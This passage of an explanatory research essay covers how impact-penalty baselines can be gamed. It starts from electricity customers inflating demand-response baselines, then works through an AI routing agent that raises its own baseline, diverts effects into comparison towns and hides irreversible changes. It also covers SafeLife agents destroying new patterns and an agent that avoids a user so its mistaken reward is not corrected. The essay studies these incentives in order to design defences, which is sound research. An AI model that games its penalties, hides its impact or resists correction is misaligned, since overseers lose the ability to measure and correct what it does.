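Chen and Kleit had no records of electricity use outside the hours for which PJM had accepted an offer, so they couldn't observe overuse directly. They looked for two indirect signs, one of which was a rise in baselines as participants gained experience. The average baseline rose by 15% over the period, while the area's peak demand rose by only 1 to 2%.

The other sign was that participants became more likely to take part on cool days after hot ones as they gained experience. On such a day, the price is low, but the baseline is too high because it includes the heavy air conditioning of the days before. A participant that responds only to prices would rather sell its reductions on the hot days, and inexperienced participants did tend to stay out on the cool ones. Chen and Kleit estimate that the effect of a cool day on the likelihood of taking part turned from negative to positive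 after around 500 hours of participation, or perhaps three months.

This is decent evidence that participants learned to exploit the baseline, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. In Chen and Kleit's main regression, each additional hour of experience is associated with a baseline 9.3 kWh higher. The figure falls to 0.9 kWh when they compare each participant only with itself over time, so most of the larger figure probably reflects big consumers taking part more often. Many participants, including many small ones, also left during the first winter, which could have raised the average baseline without any manipulation. The 500-hour figure comes from one of three models of the decision to take part. The same calculation with the other two models' coefficients gives 12 and 14 hours, or about one day of events.

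### What the schemes tried, and what economists proposed

New England's operator responded in February 2008 by raising the minimum price at which customers could offer reductions, from $50 to $121 per MWh. The company that had enrolled the mill supported the change because the operator would accept fewer offers and so update baselines more regularly. It also told customers that some of them might have increased their use while the operator was setting their baselines. The operator accepted no more of the mill's offers after the change. Customers could still inflate their use in the first five days, but the inflated baseline would not last as long.

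Some schemes charge customers who use more than their baseline during an event. In Ellman and Xiao's 2021 model, this penalty lowered the utility's cost from $5.20 to $4.40 per kWh of true reduction for a customer with an efficient battery and variable daily use. With a less efficient battery, it raised the cost from $3.00 to $4.40. Without the penalty, a customer far above its baseline can't earn anything from an event, so it has less reason to inflate the baseline or to cut its use.

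Another approach is to ask customers for their baselines and make false answers expensive. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) describes a program in which the operator calls only a random selection of customers to each event. Those it calls earn money for using less than they reported. The others pay a penalty if their use differs from their report in either direction. In one example, the operator divides 200 identical customers into ten groups and calls one group at random, paying 5 cents per kWh of reduction.

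Suppose a customer reports x kWh more than it will really use, and the penalty, invented for this example, is 5 cents times the square of the difference. If the customer has a 10% chance of being called, the false report earns 0.1 × 5x cents on average and costs 0.9 × 5x² cents. The most profitable exaggeration is then about 0.06 kWh. If the operator called half the customers each time, it would be 0.5 kWh. The method therefore limits exaggeration without eliminating it, and works best when each customer's chance of a call is low. This calculation ignores the possibility that an uncalled customer wastes electricity to match its report. Muthirayan and colleagues analyse the method mathematically. They acknowledge that customers may tire of reporting or may not know their own baselines, and expect home energy management systems to do the reporting for them.

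Operators could also pool customers. If 20 households share a baseline based on their average use, one household that uses an extra 20 kWh raises its own baseline by only 1 kWh but pays for all 20 kWh. The incentive to inflate the baseline returns if one company controls all 20 households, because it then collects the whole gain.

A more radical proposal makes the baseline irrelevant to the customer's total bill. Astier and Léautier, in *Demand Response*, point out that existing schemes let customers buy electricity at an average retail price and sell it back at the higher peak price. Naturally, customers want to sell back as much as possible, and a higher baseline lets them do so. The remedy is to make them buy their baseline in advance at the expected peak price. If that price is s and the forecast is right, the customer pays s · b in advance and gets back s · (b − y) for what it doesn't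 use:

−s · b + s · (b − y) = −s · y

The baseline cancels out, and the customer pays the market price for what it uses at the peak. Astier and Léautier prove that a manipulation-proof rebate is equivalent to this kind of pricing. They also cite reviews of field experiments suggesting that peak pricing may reduce demand more than rebates do. Getting customers to join is difficult because the old scheme gave them a valuable option for free.

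### From electricity customers to a penalised agent

A demand-response customer wants a large gap between its baseline and its use, so it has to behave differently on ordinary days and event days, and that change can reveal the manipulation. The Maine mill's draw from the grid jumped just before 7 a.m. and dropped at 6 p.m. on the days that set its baseline. An agent under an impact penalty wants a small gap. The agent in the lorry town can keep traffic at 140 vehicles an hour and wait for the baseline to rise, so its traffic record would show no such switching.

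The difference also changes which fixes help. More regular updates, New England's remedy, would have eroded the mill's false baseline, but in the town they would make the problem worse because the baseline would absorb the lorries sooner. A longer window increases the agent's total penalty but doesn't reduce the customer's gain per extra kWh. With a plain average over N weeks and a penalty on the absolute gap, a lasting jump of 40 vehicles adds 40 × (N + 1)/2 to the agent's penalty, or 400 for 19 weeks and 800 for 39.

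Customers also have advantages and worries that a trained agent may lack. They can read the rules, and the mill asked the company that had enrolled it to confirm that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. But customers also pay for wasted electricity, put up with discomfort and may fear a fine. Astier and Léautier expect less gaming from small households than from large consumers, at least until intermediaries start to act for them. An agent is penalised only through its reward function, so it could move the baseline with almost no penalty if that function leaves out the side effects.

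Some of this experience applies to AI agents. The mill's meter readings were accurate and the operator followed its own rule, yet the baseline was about 3 MW too high, so checking the data for errors wouldn't have been enough to prevent the overestimate.

Of these cases, the controller in the Honolulu simulation is the most like the routing agent, but its designers gave it the baseline rule and had it plan more than a month ahead. A trained agent would have to discover the same opportunity from its rewards. Chen and Kleit's participants may have learned something similar through experience, but they too could read the rule.

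## Would a frozen baseline or independently gathered data prevent it?

With a frozen baseline, the agent's actions can't affect the prediction, because engineers fit the baseline once, to data from before deployment. The term in Dₜ drops out of the derivative, so each extra vehicle above the baseline adds a penalty of λ every week it stays on the road, and waiting doesn't reduce that penalty.

Freezing the baseline works only if the model takes no live inputs, such as the delay on the main road. The early data must also be free of the agent's influence, which they won't be if the company ran a pilot first. The main drawback is that the engineers can't update the model, even as the town changes and the model's predictions get worse.

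### The cost of an old forecast

Suppose the town grows, and background traffic on the residential road (the traffic without the agent) rises from 100 to 110 vehicles an hour. The agent adds 40, so y = 150. Its true impact is 40, but the frozen baseline is still 100, so the agent is penalized for 50. These numbers are invented, like the others for the town.

With a penalty on the absolute gap, the extra penalty doesn't change what the agent does with its own lorries, since each one adds λ either way. But, as with the school traffic, the agent can now reduce its penalty by 10λ a week by driving ten of the residents' cars off the road. If background traffic falls instead, the penalty can reward the agent for having an impact. For example, if a factory closes and the road would carry only 80 vehicles without the agent, the agent is penalised for a gap of 20 if it stays away, but not penalised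 at all if it sends 20 lorries past the houses.

A squared penalty also distorts the agent's decisions about its own lorries. With λ = 1, its 40 vehicles add 40² = 1,600 to the penalty when measured from an up-to-date baseline of 110, but 50² − 10² = 2,400 when measured from the frozen baseline of 100, although they do the same harm. The further traffic drifts upwards, the more this penalty discourages the agent from useful work.

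### Agents that destroyed new patterns

The clearest experimental result comes from an extreme case, where the baseline is the starting state. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game of growing and dying cells that was later used to test attainable utility preservation. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. An agent that restored a cell got the λ back.

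On boards where nothing changed by itself, the penalty helped a little. In a task where agents had to remove unwanted cells, setting λ = 1 cut damage to the fragile green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task that agents completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

Other boards contained "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random. There the same penalty had the opposite effect on the yellow patterns:

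| λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A score of about 0.1 for the yellow patterns is noise, so the unpenalised agent left them alone. The penalised agents destroyed them to bring the board closer to its starting state, except at λ = 1.5, where the patterns survived because the agent did almost nothing. At λ = 0.5 the agent still did most of its task and damaged slightly less of the green, so a designer checking only those two columns would have thought the penalty was working. The penalised agents also stayed on the board much longer, about 990 steps instead of 131. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that each new level soon brings large penalties, which discourages agents from moving on.

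The effect wasn't universal. When the task was to create patterns instead of removing them, disruption of the yellow cells stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5. Wainwright and Eckersley also didn't expect such a crude penalty to do well on changing boards, and an engineer's traffic forecast would go out of date more slowly than a starting state does. But the penalty creates the same incentive that a frozen forecast gives the routing agent once the town has changed.

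Turner and colleagues later used the same game, but compared each action with doing nothing at that step instead of comparing the board with its starting state, so their baseline changed as the board did. Side effects fell on the boards with spawners, but the side-effect score counts only green cells, so it doesn't show whether the yellow patterns were any safer.

### Four baselines for one road

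Independent baseline data promise to solve both problems, because they follow the changes in the town without passing through the agent's hands. Here is the same road, with traffic at 150 and a true impact of 40, measured in four ways:

| Baseline | b | Measured impact, y − b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen before deployment | 100 | 50 | +10 |
| Fully refitted to the road's current traffic | 150 | 0 | −40 |
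| Clean comparison town | 110 | 40 | 0 |
| Comparison town that receives a quarter of the agent's effect | 120 | 30 | −10 |

The first and last rows are equally far from the truth. The agent can't change the frozen baseline in the first row, but it may be able to change the baseline in the last row by sending more of its effect into the comparison town.

The last row is an instance of a general formula. Let B be the background traffic and suppose the baseline is a plain average of many records. A share p of them carries the agent's full effect Δ, and the rest carry none of it. Then

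b = (1 − p) · B + p · (B + Δ) = B + pΔ

Since actual traffic is B + Δ, the measured impact is

y − b = (1 − p)Δ

With p = 0.25 and Δ = 40, the measured impact (1 − p)Δ is 30, the same as when every record carries a quarter of the effect. The value of p is 0 for a clean comparison and 1 for a full refit. Measured impact settles at (1 − p)Δ only if p stays constant. In the earlier case of a model fitted to all data since six weeks before deployment, p is (n − 1)/(n + 5) in week n and approaches 1, so the measured gap shrank as 240/(n + 5).

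The agent's penalty for each vehicle falls by the same factor, to λ(1 − p). Engineers could divide by 1 − p to recover the 40, but this would magnify any noise in the counts. They would also need to know p, which the agent's routes may change.

The formula also holds only if the clean records describe the present. If they date from before deployment, when B was 100, the measured impact is (1 − p)(Δ + drift). With p = 0.2, the baseline is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110 and the measured impact is 40. This happens to be correct because the stale records overstate the impact by as much as the contaminated ones understate it, so the errors cancel. To choose that p, the engineers would already need to know the drift and the agent's effect.

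### Leaving some places alone

The comparison town supplies the missing outcome only if traffic in both towns would have changed in the same way without the agent, which could mean by the same number of vehicles or by the same percentage. Suppose traffic on the comparison town's road rose from 60 to 66 vehicles an hour. If engineers add six vehicles to the old baseline of 100, they get 106 and an impact of 44. If they add 10%, they get 110 and an impact of 40. Traffic counts from before deployment may help them choose, if traffic had already grown in both towns during that period.

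One town can also have its own surprises, such as a new school. Averaging over several towns reduces this problem, but they all go without the agent's deliveries.

Spillover can push the estimate either way. Cars diverted into the comparison town make the agent's impact look smaller, as on the parallel street described earlier. If cheap deliveries lead fewer people to drive to shops there, the town's traffic falls and the impact looks larger. The agent gains when its impact looks smaller, and it may be able to cause this directly. Suppose the penalty covers only the first town. Each lorry the agent sends through the second town raises b by one vehicle and lowers the agent's penalty by λ, so 40 lorries would reduce its measured impact to zero, even though both towns would be worse off.

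The engineers can bar the company's lorries from the comparison town, but that doesn't keep out diverted cars. They can pick a town further away, which reduces spillover but probably also makes the two towns less alike. Penalising the agent for traffic in the comparison town would require a baseline for that town, which would have the same problem.

### Switching the agent off

The engineers could instead compare the town with itself by switching the agent off in randomly chosen weeks, a design called a switchback that has become common on online platforms. With random timing, the agent is the only reason the off weeks differ, on average, from the on weeks. The whole town switches together, so no road serves as a control for its neighbour. To switch the agent off, the engineers would also have to decide what "doing nothing" means for a dispatcher.

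But the agent's effects continue after it is switched off. In the earlier example, the 8 lorries vanish at once, but the 32 diverted drivers have got used to the shortcut. Each week that the agent is off, half of those still using the shortcut give it up. In the first week 16 remain, the counter reads 126 and the agent's impact appears to be 150 − 126 = 24. By the fifth week only one remains and the estimate is 39. If the engineers discard the first four weeks, they lose five weeks of service for one usable count. They also need to discard some weeks after switching the agent back on, while the drivers return.

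Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyse systems in which the effects of the past fade at this sort of steady rate. With the usual designs, the error shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, whereas without lingering effects it could shrink as T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore requires an experiment eight times as long, rather than the four times that would be enough without lingering effects. Discarding the data from a well-chosen stretch after each switch recovers nearly all of the faster rate.

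Choosing that stretch requires some idea of how long effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) bases the best design on an assumed duration and offers a way to estimate that duration from data. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off: frequent switching keeps on and off periods comparable, but long periods give earlier effects time to fade. Running for longer doesn't fully resolve it. According to *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020), a switchback needs a long run to collect enough data but relies on the market changing little in the meantime. The engineers want off weeks because the town is changing, so a long run may not meet that condition.

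The lorry town looks like a poor candidate for other reasons too. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution where effects linger, regions interact in complex ways, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. At least the first three probably apply to a delivery network.

Permanent effects are a worse problem than slow ones. If 12 of the drivers never go back to the main road, off-week traffic never falls below 122 and the measured impact never exceeds 28, however long the engineers wait. An agent trained against this baseline would be penalized for its lorries and for temporary diversions, but in the long run it would not be penalized for irreversible changes, which impact penalties were mainly supposed to prevent.

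The agent might also influence the off weeks on purpose. If it knew the schedule, it could leave a backlog of parcels that customers would have to collect by car, and each of those trips would raise the baseline. Unannounced random dates make this harder, though an agent that always keeps a backlog wouldn't need to know them.

Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, so even a truly idle agent may not be equivalent to an absent one. In SafeLife, for example, cells next to the agent can neither appear nor die, whatever the agent does. In the town, residents who know the lorries will be back next week may not bother to change their routes.

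### Random control groups

Medical statisticians have studied a problem similar to the refitting one. Doctors use a risk score to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Because of the aspirin, fewer high-risk women fall ill. A new score fitted to the results would underestimate their risk without treatment, and doctors who trusted it might stop giving aspirin to women who need it.

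*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests withholding the score for a randomly selected group of patients. Doctors treat these patients as they would if no score existed, so their outcomes show what the risk would be without it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, develops the idea further and compares it with freezing the score and with refitting it to everyone.

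The engineers can't simply search existing records for a control group. Women who received a score but no aspirin aren't a suitable control group, because the score influenced who went untreated. The lorry-free hours in the earlier example failed for the same reason. The records of scored patients also can't determine what the risk would have been without the score unless something else is known, because many different underlying risks fit the same records.

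Let N be the number of patients per unit of time, and let excess harm mean the harm from treating people less well than a perfect score would allow. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, as long as the true risk keeps drifting, excess harm grows at least in proportion to N under either freezing or naive refitting. With a control group it can grow as N^(2/3), so a population a thousand times larger has only a hundred times the excess harm. That rate requires more frequent refits as N grows. On a fixed schedule, drift between refits still affects everybody, and the result is more modest: excess harm with a control group is about the same as under an idealised method that could observe unscored outcomes without adding any harm.

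In one worked example, a health service sees 80,000 pregnancies a year and refits its score every five years. The best size for the control group is about 10,300 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%. A second estimation method gives about 13,300, but the expected number of cases barely changes (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size isn't critical. The estimates of how accuracy improves with sample size come from synthetic data, because the original patient data wasn't available.

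Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from thousands of women, though it sounds unethical, confines the harm to the control group, while the alternatives make the score wrong for the whole population. They accept that this argument fails where nobody can be allowed to go without the score. A control group is easier to justify for a delivery service than for a maternity ward, although residents of the control areas might still question their slower deliveries.

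Spillover threatens this design too. Doctors may learn from scored patients which signs matter and apply the lesson to unscored ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each doctor to only one of the two groups. Roads are harder to separate. If the engineers keep the agent off a random 20 of the town's 200 roads, drivers avoiding the lorries will use those 20 instead.

The standard remedy is cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups of interacting units together, such as districts or towns. It makes the estimate much less precise. If chance moves the traffic on each road up or down by about 20 vehicles, and the roads vary independently, the average of 20 control roads is off by about 20/√20, or 4.5 vehicles. If those roads lie in two districts, and traffic on all the roads within a district rises and falls together, they count as only two observations. The typical error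 is then 20/√2, or 14 vehicles, which is more than the drift of 10 that the engineers were trying to measure.

The medical theory also doesn't address the main difficulty in the lorry example, which is that the routing agent, unlike a risk score, gains when the control group's outcomes change. Randomisation makes the groups comparable before the agent starts work, but the agent can still treat the control districts differently afterwards.

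### When the agent is everywhere

Companies often release a system in stages, so some places go without it for a while. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation company that tests a new model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. During the trial, the rest of the region can serve as a comparison. After the full release, p approaches 1, and the last clean estimate starts to go out of date like any other frozen baseline.

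A rival's system can hide an agent's impact just as effectively. Suppose a second company runs a similar agent in the comparison town, and it also adds 40 vehicles an hour. Both roads now carry 150 vehicles an hour, so each company could cite the other's town as evidence that its own impact is zero. The engineers wanted to measure the effect of running an agent, but the comparison only measures how the two agents' effects differ.

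People in other fields already report a shortage of untouched data. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a library that estimates how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. According to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*, Speer stopped updating it because machine-written text had got into the sources. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote. The last version remains available, so Speer in effect chose a frozen baseline over a contaminated one.

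Deliberately creating a control condition can also become difficult. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the estimated speed-up too low. It considers the new data unreliable, partly for other reasons such as lower pay for participants. If the same thing happened in the lorry town, the districts willing to give up the agent would be those where it made the least difference.

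A clean comparison is easiest to arrange before a system spreads. Maintaining it means a control district has to go without the service for as long as the comparison lasts.

### Slower and more selective refits

If engineers can't run a control group, the simplest compromise between freezing the baseline and refitting it is to refit slowly. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the agent's total charge for a lasting jump of 40 vehicles from 400 to 4,000. But it also raises the charge for a lasting drift of 10 from 100 to 1,000, because the smoothing rule applies equally to all traffic. If the town's traffic grows steadily by half a vehicle a week, a baseline with α = 0.01 ends up 50 vehicles behind the actual count.

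Scheduled refits are more promising, but an agent can exploit them if the new baseline is fitted only to a short period known in advance. If background traffic stays at 100 and the engineers replace the baseline once a year, an agent that adds 40 vehicles at the start of the year and keeps them there incurs a penalty of 40 × 52 = 2,080 before the first refit. That is about five times the 400 it would incur under weekly refitting. But if the engineers fit the new model only to the last six weeks before the refit, the agent can wait until then to add its 40 vehicles, incur a penalty of 40 × 6 = 240, and run them without penalty from the new year onwards. Its total penalty is then lower than under weekly refitting. The paper mill in Maine benefited from a similarly short window of five days. Fitting the baseline to the whole year's data, or to weeks that the engineers pick at random afterwards,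 would remove this advantage.

Refitting the baseline only when its forecast becomes inaccurate is riskier than refitting on a fixed schedule, because the agent can make the forecast inaccurate and so control when refitting happens.

Another option is to refit only on vetted data. The counts are genuine, so the engineers would have to check them for the agent's influence rather than for faulty counters. They could, for instance, use the company's delivery logs to subtract its own lorries before each refit. With 8 lorries and 32 diverted drivers, the cleaned count is 142, so the baseline moves to 142 and the measured impact is 8. Subtracting the lorries removes the agent's direct effect but leaves the larger, indirect effect of the diverted drivers in the baseline.

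The engineers could also move the baseline only for changes they can trace to an outside cause, such as the number of pupils at a new school. If they can account for 6 of the 10 vehicles of drift, the baseline becomes 106 and the measured impact 44. The error is in the same direction as with a frozen baseline but smaller, and the agent can exploit this method only by influencing the outside evidence. Tracing every change seems feasible for a town's roads but much less so for a recommender system with millions of users.

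### Comparing old and new snapshots

Keeping old versions of the model takes almost no resources. In the town, the snapshot from before deployment predicts 100 and the latest refit predicts 150, so the engineers can see that the baseline has moved by 50. They can't tell how much of that is drift and how much is the agent's effect, because one difference can't determine two unknowns. The gap could come from a drift of 10 and an effect of 40, a drift of 50 and no effect, or a drift of −10 and an effect of 60.

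The choice of snapshots also matters. Once the baseline includes the lorries, the versions from weeks 80 and 100 are practically identical, so the town looks stable. The rise shows only in comparison with a snapshot from before deployment. The timing of the rise may help identify its cause, since a jump in the week of deployment points to the agent, but a rise spread over 100 weeks looks like ordinary growth.

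Machine learning researchers call changes in a model's data "concept drift". Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes that most definitions refer only to a change in the overall distribution, without specifying which part of the process behind the data has changed. In Barboza's simulations, drifts with different causes left different statistical patterns. Engineers might therefore be able to tell causes apart in a system whose structure they already understand, though this would be harder with an agent rewarded for resembling normal growth.

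*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing drift detectors can detect changes caused by a model's own predictions. One detector, which checks for rising prediction errors, failed in every scenario tested because the feedback didn't make the predictions worse and sometimes made them better. It would fail on the refitted baseline for the same reason. Another detector, which checks the data directly, usually detected changes that a model caused, but it can't distinguish them from drift with an outside cause.

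Gower-Winter and colleagues' own method tests for feedback by intervening. In some cases it replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at fixed intervals, and checks whether the incoming data follow. In simulations without feedback, it raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. It worked on two real datasets to which the researchers had added artificial feedback, but failed on a third where one of the two classes was extremely rare. No real dataset with known feedback was available for testing. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which they acknowledge may be unethical or impractical.

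In the town, the engineers could do the equivalent by varying the agent's routes at random. Suppose they cut its use of the residential road by a quarter in some periods, and traffic falls by 10 once habits have adjusted. If the effect is proportional, the agent accounts for 40 of the difference of 50 between the snapshots, and the other 10 is drift. Residents keep most of their deliveries during the test, but the measured effect is only a quarter as large as with a complete shutdown, so the engineers need about sixteen times as many observations for the same relative precision.

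Until they have such an estimate, they can use the old snapshot as a limit and not let the baseline rise more than 10 vehicles above it without independent evidence. Absorption could then lower the agent's penalty by at most 10λ a week, but they would have to investigate every road where traffic really had grown by more than 10 vehicles.

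## Can the agent's objective be designed so that changing the data gains it nothing?

Instead of protecting the data, the engineers could change how the agent is scored, so that moving the baseline no longer raises its score. Researchers have proposed several designs of this kind for learned or changeable reward functions, for recommender systems and for reward hacking in general (an agent scoring well in ways its designer wouldn't want). None of these designs was built for an impact baseline, so applying them to the lorry town extends the researchers' work.

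### Scoring plans with today's baseline

An agent that can alter its own reward function could change it to give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts the future each plan would lead to and scores it with its current reward function. The agent gains nothing by planning to raise its rewards this way, because it doesn't use the changed function to score plans.

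In the town, the agent would use today's baseline in the same way. In week k it would maximise

Σ (over weeks t ≥ k) [ Rₜ − λ · |yₜ − b_k| ]

Adding 40 vehicles for 100 weeks earned the agent a reward of 500 and a penalty of only 400, because the refits kept shrinking the gap between the traffic and the baseline. Measured against today's baseline of 100, the same plan has a penalty of 4,000, so the agent doesn't add the vehicles. The agent plans again next week with whatever baseline the engineers then have, so the penalty can adjust to the new school, which would be impossible with a frozen baseline.

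Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of such an agent. One plans as though it will always use its current reward function. The other anticipates that it will later follow a different function, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while the agent that ignores it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

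Both versions have counterparts in the town. As in an earlier example, suppose u extra vehicles earn 40u − u²/2 a week, the agent pays half the squared gap, and the engineers replace the baseline completely after week 1. The best choices over two weeks are:

| How the agent scores its plan | Vehicles added in week 1 | Vehicles added in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each week against that week's refitted baseline | 24 | 32 |
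| Both weeks against today's baseline, ignoring the refit | 20 | 30 |
| Both weeks against today's baseline, anticipating the refit | 16 | 28 |

The agent in the first row adds four vehicles only to raise next week's baseline. The agent in the last row holds back so that a lower count now will leave its later self less room for lorries. The same motive would lead it to resist a refit that correctly included the school traffic, so its restraint is less welcome than it may sound.

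The agent in the middle row has no reason to influence the refit in either direction. But if the refits continue, its traffic still climbs towards 140, as the short-sighted agent's did earlier.

The design also requires "today's baseline" to mean a forecast made today. If it means today's model with live inputs, the agent can still raise the prediction by slowing the main road. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function can't affect the world, and that assumption would fail here if drivers planned their journeys around the published forecast. Finally, if the agent learns from the penalties it actually receives, it learns from refitted baselines, so the engineers would have to recalculate those penalties for training.

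### A learning process the agent can't steer

Another approach lets the agent plan for future updates but requires that it can't steer them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two versions of this requirement for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols,

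P(R | h) = Σ (over environments μ) P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function and h is the history of the agent's actions and observations. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced.

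The paper's example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

- If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals which career is right. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the two would disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so the process can be influenced.
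- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

In the riggable case, the child would ask the mother even if asking took 1 point off the score under either career, because 9 is still more than 1. The child accepts a loss by both standards to be judged by the easier one. An agent in the town does something similar when it sends extra lorries in week 1 only to raise the baseline.

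A refitted baseline is riggable because its expected value rises with the number of lorries. Making it unriggable wouldn't be enough to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing the data. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent now earns it by losing, which is much easier.

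The town could have the same problem. Suppose the road would carry 100 vehicles every week without the agent. The agent adds 20 in wet weeks and keeps 20 away in dry weeks, so its true impact is always 20. The engineers can take the baseline from either of two comparison roads. Half the weeks are wet. The first road carries 120 vehicles in wet weeks and 80 in dry weeks, and the second carries 80 in wet weeks and 120 in dry weeks. The agent's measured impact is zero every week against the first road and 40 every week against the second. Both baselines average 100, so an agent that can influence which road the engineers use can hide its impact completely without changing the average.

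Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Engineers do this when they adjust the refit in response to the agent's behaviour.

### Data from a world the agent didn't touch

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent stayed off, forging the note achieves nothing. The general method replaces the agent's actual history with the histories that a fixed default policy would have produced.

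They tested this on a small grid, with the father one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right. The money lay above the starting square and the stethoscope below it, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the correct career was whichever one she would name. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and counted half of each reward if it asked neither.

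| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a coin toss | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because the answer takes effect only if it asks. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes straight for the money, since asking would commit it to medicine. A routing agent could similarly benefit from keeping engineers away from counts that would lower its baseline.

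For the town, the method would replace b(Dₜ(π)) with b(Dₜ(π̄)), where π̄ is the default policy. The agent's choices would no longer affect the baseline, and the data term in the derivative would disappear. But Dₜ(π̄) is the traffic record of a town without the agent, which is what the baseline is supposed to estimate. Engineers who had that record could use it as the baseline without refitting anything. This circularity doesn't arise when the aim is to learn what a user wants, because the hypothetical data are then used to infer something else.

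The method therefore defines the data a good baseline would be fitted to but doesn't supply that data. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to estimate the hypothetical outcome if the same stable mechanisms operate in the actual and hypothetical worlds. That condition may not hold if drivers have changed their habits because of the lorries. Everitt and colleagues also point out that such an agent can ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. If the engineers repaired their model because the lorries had exposed a fault in it, the agent's penalty might never reflect the repair.

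Everitt and colleagues' other uninfluenceable design, direct learning, treats the data as evidence about a fixed unknown, which in the town would be the background traffic. The agent can't change the true background, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the designer's model of how the agent affects the counts. A model that included the lorries but not the diverted drivers would be wrong in the same way as engineers who subtract only the lorries.

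### Leaving one path out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise these ideas in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent maximises only those of its effects on the score that don't pass through the delicate part. To evaluate an action, it calculates the score as though the delicate variables had the values they would have under a default action, and lets everything else respond normally.

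In their small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this. A path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person stayed on the short route, so it takes the long one. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route.

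In the town, the baseline would be the delicate variable. The agent wouldn't send lorries to raise it, but it would make use of a baseline that had risen for another reason, such as the bridge closure. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default value by simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, applying a simple rule for how the variable normally changes, or keeping the variable at its present value. Their framework covers both of the earlier designs, because the simulation amounts to using data from a default policy and keeping the present value amounts to scoring with today's baseline.

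It also makes explicit the shared difficulty that experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but can't check in a town that runs only once.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three default values in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, and used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy. Across 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

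### Shorter horizons with human foresight

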